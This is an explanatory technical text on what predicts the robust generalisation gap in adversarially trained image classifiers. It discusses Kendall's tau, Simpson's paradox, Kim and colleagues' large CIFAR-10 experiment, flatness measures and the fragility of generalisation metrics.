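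| Architecture | Standard accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.72 | 44.27 | 3.60 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.05 | 49.05 | 4.57 |
| Inception-V3 | 76.05 | 49.59 | 5.91 |
| WRN-28-10 | 82.99 | 50.67 | 9.52 |

Across the four networks in the table, test robustness rises with the gap. VGG-16, an older convolutional design, has the smallest gap and is the least robust on test images. WRN-28-10 has a gap more than twice as large, but under AutoAttack it classifies 640 more of the 10,000 test images correctly. If both gaps were measured with AutoAttack, robust training accuracy is 47.87% for VGG-16 and 60.19% for WRN-28-10, so the larger network is more robust on both sets of images and its lead is bigger on the training images.

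The other seven methods also have a smaller gap and a lower AutoAttack accuracy on VGG-16 than on WRN-28-10. The differences in test accuracy range from 5.93 to 7.53 points, whereas some of this research group's other figures differ by suspiciously constant amounts.

### Kendall's coefficient and Simpson's paradox

Kendall's rank correlation coefficient, τ, measures how well two quantities agree on the order of a set of networks. Take every possible pair of networks. Let C be the number of pairs in which the network with the larger gap also has the higher test accuracy, and D the number in which it has the lower one. For n networks,

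$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The coefficient τ is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if they are exactly reversed. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs are in the same order. Only the order matters, so the relation between the two quantities doesn't have to be a straight line.

The eight methods on VGG-16 and WRN-28-10 give 16 networks and 120 pairs:

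| Pairs compared | Same order | Opposite order | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both VGG-16 | 8 | 20 | −0.43 |
| Both WRN-28-10 | 6 | 22 | −0.57 |
| One of each | 54 | 10 | 0.69 |
| All pairs | 68 | 52 | 0.13 |

Within either architecture, a smaller gap tends to go with better test robustness, but across all 16 networks the relation is slightly reversed. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds inside every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. It happens here because changing the architecture moves the gap and the test accuracy in the same direction, and by more than changing the method does.

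### An experiment with 1,344 networks

Kim and colleagues looked for properties of a trained network that predict its gap. They trained CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs with nearly every combination of eight choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18, WRN-28-10, WRN-34-10 |
| Training method | Ordinary, plain adversarial training, TRADES, MART |
| Attack steps in training | 1, 10 |
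| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent, with or without AWP |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128, 256 |
| Crops and flips | No, yes |
| Extra data | No, yes |
| Early stopping | No, yes |

The three adversarial methods give 1,152 combinations. Ordinary training has no attack steps to vary, so it adds only 192, for a total of 1,344 networks.

The networks' PGD-10 gaps at a radius of 8/255 ranged from 0 to 70 points. Some networks correctly classified 100% of their training images under attack, but none correctly classified more than 65% of the test images under attack. A network with perfect training robustness therefore had a gap of at least 35 points.

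A single τ for all 1,344 networks could hide a Simpson's paradox, so Kim and colleagues also calculated τ in two other ways. The first, taken from research on ordinary training, changes one choice at a time, keeps the other seven the same, and averages the resulting values of τ. These values varied widely. For the loss on adversarial training images, changing only the number of attack steps gave an average τ of −0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.51. Much of this spread is unavoidable because each such comparison involves only two networks, so τ has to be 1 or −1. An average of −0.86 then implies a standard deviation of 0.51.

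Their own alternative reverses this by fixing one choice, letting the other seven vary, and averaging τ over the options for the fixed choice. With it, they found a relation between the gap and the size of the weights, measured as the logarithm of the product of all the layers' norms. This measure is roughly 50 to 100 for a ResNet-18 and 140 to 200 for a WRN-28-10, so in a comparison that mixes the networks, it mostly reflects their architecture. Its τ with the gap was 0.18 across all networks but 0.37 when the architecture was fixed.

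### What predicts the gap, and what predicts test accuracy

Kim and colleagues calculated their measures on the training images alone. Three of them cover the range from strong to negligible correlation with the gap:

- The **adversarial training loss** is the average cross-entropy on PGD-10 versions of the training images. Its τ with the gap is −0.78, so in about 89% of pairs the network with the lower loss has the larger gap.
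- The **input-gradient norm** is the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to an unaltered image, averaged over the images. It measures how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in the image. Its τ is −0.42, so the network with the larger gradients has the smaller gap in about 71% of pairs.
- **Estimated sharpness** is how much the loss on unaltered images rises when the weights take one short step in a harmful direction. Its τ is −0.07, which is little better than guessing.

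They then repeated the calculation using robust test accuracy instead of the gap. The table also includes three other measures. Path norm is the sum of the network's outputs when every weight is squared and the input is an image of all ones. The weight-gradient norm is the length of the gradient with respect to the weights. Average-case flatness comes from Stutz and colleagues, and despite its name, a higher value means a sharper loss.

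| Measure | τ with the gap | τ with test robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training loss | −0.78 | −0.58 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| Average-case flatness | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Estimated sharpness | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| Weight-gradient norm | 0.07 | 0.37 |

A measure's correlation with the gap often differs from its correlation with test accuracy. Path norm correlates moderately with the gap but not with test accuracy, while the reverse is true of the weight-gradient norm. Larger input gradients go with a smaller gap but also with slightly lower test accuracy, so increasing them to shrink the gap might not improve test accuracy.

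Kim and colleagues ran a regression on networks with an adversarial training loss of at most 1.5, a limit that excludes networks with little robustness. The adversarial training loss and the input-gradient norm together explained 91% of the variance in the gap, but only 9% of the variance in test robust accuracy. The best pair of measures for test robust accuracy explained 48%.

The gap is easier to predict because one of its two terms is robust training accuracy, which the loss on attacked training images very nearly measures. Test accuracy also varied less than training accuracy among the robust networks, so differences in the gap came largely from training accuracy.

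### When a larger gap goes with a more robust network

The adversarial training loss correlates with both the gap and test robust accuracy strongly enough to set a minimum for the correlation between those two. The network with the lower loss has the larger gap in about 89% of pairs and the higher test robust accuracy in about 79%. Both must be true in at least 68% of pairs, and in those the network with the larger gap is also more robust on test images. Across all 1,344 networks, τ between the gap and test robust accuracy is therefore at least 0.36.

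Much of this comes from the mix of networks. One in seven had ordinary training, which in most cases leaves a network with little robustness and almost no gap. About a quarter of all pairs contain one of these networks and an adversarially trained one, and the adversarially trained network will usually have both the larger gap and the higher robust test accuracy. Networks trained against a single-step attack can add to the effect if their training ends in catastrophic overfitting.

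The relation reverses in a more uniform collection, the 19 variants of adversarial training that Stutz and colleagues compared, nearly all on a ResNet-18. There, τ between the gap and test robust accuracy is −0.60, so the variant with the smaller gap is more robust in about four pairs out of five. Most of these networks were trained to the end without early stopping, and robust overfitting had usually lowered the test robustness of the variants with the largest gaps.

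In the larger experiment, Kim and colleagues found high test robustness in networks that fit their training images only moderately well, with an adversarial training loss between 0.5 and 1.0. A loss of 0.5 on an image means the network gives the correct class a probability of 61%, and a loss of 1.0 means 37%. Networks with a loss below 0.5 had larger gaps and were often less robust on test images. Kim and colleagues conclude that lowering the training loss or raising the margin beyond a certain point can do harm.

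### The check on RobustBench networks

Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis on more than 100 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks that other researchers had shared through RobustBench. The networks included transformers and models trained on generated images. The adversarial training loss, the loss on unaltered images, two related measures of margin and the input-gradient norm remained consistently correlated with the gap on all three datasets.

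RobustBench collects networks with high robust accuracy, so a contrast between robust and non-robust networks can't be the main reason for these correlations. The first experiment also supports this, since τ between adversarial training loss and the gap was still −0.76 among the networks with a loss of at most 1.5.

Path norm did worse. Its τ with the gap was only 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on CIFAR-100. When Kim and colleagues compared only networks with the same architecture, the average τ rose to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on CIFAR-100, but the CIFAR-10 values varied widely between architectures. They couldn't control for early stopping or other training settings because the shared networks don't come with that information.

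### The dispute over flat minima

Many researchers expect a network to generalise better if its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. The loss on new images is a slightly shifted version of the loss on the training images, so weights in a wide, flat valley should still give a low loss after the shift. Stutz and colleagues found strong support for this under adversarial attack, but Kim and colleagues found that measures of flatness mostly correlate poorly with the robust generalisation gap, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

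Stutz and colleagues measure the rise in adversarial loss after a random change ν to the weights w:

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_{w+\nu}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),y\big).$$

They draw ten random changes, each up to half the size of the weights in every layer, and attack the images again after each one. Estimated sharpness is a different quantity:

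$$\max_{\|v\|_2\le 0.1}\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x),y\big)-\ell\big(f_w(x),y\big).$$

The studies differ in other ways as well:

| | Average-case flatness study | Estimated sharpness study |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | On images attacked again after each weight change | On unaltered images |
| Weight change | Random, relative to each layer's weights | One harmful step of fixed length |
| Images | 1,000 test images | All training images |
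| Networks | Adversarially trained, mostly ResNet-18, mostly without early stopping | Three architectures, with and without adversarial training and early stopping |
| Outcome | Adversarial loss on test images | Gap in robust accuracy |

A fixed step length is a problem because many networks compute the same function after all their weights double or halve. When Stutz and colleagues rescaled their baseline this way, scaling the weights up reduced its largest curvature from 1,990 to 505 and scaling them down raised it to 7,936, but neither affected robustness. Making the weight change relative to the size of each layer avoids this problem. But scale can't be the whole explanation, because Kim and colleagues tried a version of sharpness that adjusts for scale and its τ with the gap was only 0.04.

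The choice of loss may matter more. Stutz and colleagues argue that flatness of the loss on unaltered images shouldn't be expected to correlate with robustness. A network that has memorised its training images gives the correct class a probability close to 1, which makes the loss nearly zero and its gradient tiny. A small change to the weights then barely raises the loss, so the loss seems flat even though the network's gap is large. This could explain the reversed correlation that Kim and colleagues found among well-fitted networks trained without early stopping, where lower estimated sharpness went with a larger gap. With early stopping, the correlation was close to zero.

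Stutz and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.85 between average-case flatness and adversarial test loss. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so it isn't comparable with τ. The correlation is 0.54 for worst-case flatness, which is based on the most harmful change to the weights. Stutz and colleagues use loss on test images rather than a gap, so the two studies might have measured different things.

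But the choice of outcome doesn't explain the disagreement on its own. Across the same 19 variants, sharper networks had larger gaps, and average-case flatness correlated more strongly with the gap in robust accuracy (τ = 0.67) than with robust test error (τ = 0.49). One exception was a variant with a different activation function, which had the sharpest loss of all (1.71, compared with 1.21 for the baseline) but a test accuracy 2.8 points higher than the baseline's.

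Kim and colleagues also calculated average-case flatness, on training images, and their results partly agree with the other study's. The measure's τ with test robust accuracy was −0.42, so sharper networks were again less robust on new images. Its τ with the gap was −0.36, the opposite sign from the other study. This would be expected from their mix of networks, because those less robust on test images also tended to have smaller gaps. When they left out the networks with a high adversarial training loss, the correlation with the gap shrank to −0.15. Flatter adversarial loss therefore went with better test robustness in both studies, but its relation to the gap depended on which networks were included.

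### How fragile such measures can be

A correlation across one set of networks may not hold when the training recipe changes. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures of generalisation are "fragile", meaning that a small change in training that barely affects test error can change the measure enormously or reverse its trend. They trained their networks in the ordinary way, so the evidence bears only indirectly on adversarial robustness.

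In a ResNet-50 trained with stochastic gradient descent on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of clothing, path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the number of training images grew. With Adam, another common optimiser, at the same learning rate, it fluctuated around 0.1. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it started above 100,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude. Test error stayed similar throughout.

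Path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted every training image, and after that point it fell with stochastic gradient descent and rose with Adam. Zhang and Louis propose that anyone who introduces a measure should test it in three ways:

1. Change the optimiser and learning rate, and check that the measure stays stable when test error does.
2. Change the dataset or add wrong labels, and check that the measure recognises the harder problem.
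3. Keep training after the network has fitted all its training images, and check that the measure settles down.

One objection is that a good measure should respond to the optimiser, because the optimiser influences which function the network learns. Zhang and Louis accept this where predictions or test error change, but they object to measures that swing widely when neither does. A measure can also be stable and still barely correlate with the gap. Zhang and Louis found that measures based on the number of weights were very stable, but in Kim and colleagues' experiment the number of weights had a τ of −0.03 with the gap.

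By this standard, the evidence for path norm as a predictor of the robust gap is weak. All 1,344 networks used stochastic gradient descent with the same pattern of learning-rate cuts, so the experiment didn't include the changes that disrupted path norm's predictions on Fashion-MNIST. Average-case flatness has passed more of these tests. Stutz and colleagues varied the learning-rate schedule, batch size and optimiser. They also measured flatness during training and found that the loss became sharper as robust overfitting set in. But they trained only on CIFAR-10, so they didn't test whether flatness reflects differences in difficulty between datasets.

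Averaging can also hide failures. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, tested whether 24 measures could predict which of two ordinary networks had the larger standard gap, using more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They judged each measure by its worst result across the different kinds of change to the training setup, and none did better than a coin flip. Several did well on average, but each of these was wrong every time for at least one kind of change.

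The strongest correlation in the adversarial experiment also varies. When Kim and colleagues fixed the architecture, τ between adversarial training loss and the gap averaged −0.78 and barely differed between architectures. When they fixed the training method, it averaged −0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.39 across the four methods. Much of that spread probably comes from the ordinarily trained networks, whose gaps are too small and too similar to rank reliably.

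Adversarial training loss and input-gradient norm have one advantage over path norm because they depend only on the function a network computes, not on the size of its weights. But both are based on cross-entropy, so rescaling the network's scores still changes them, even though it doesn't change the exact gap.
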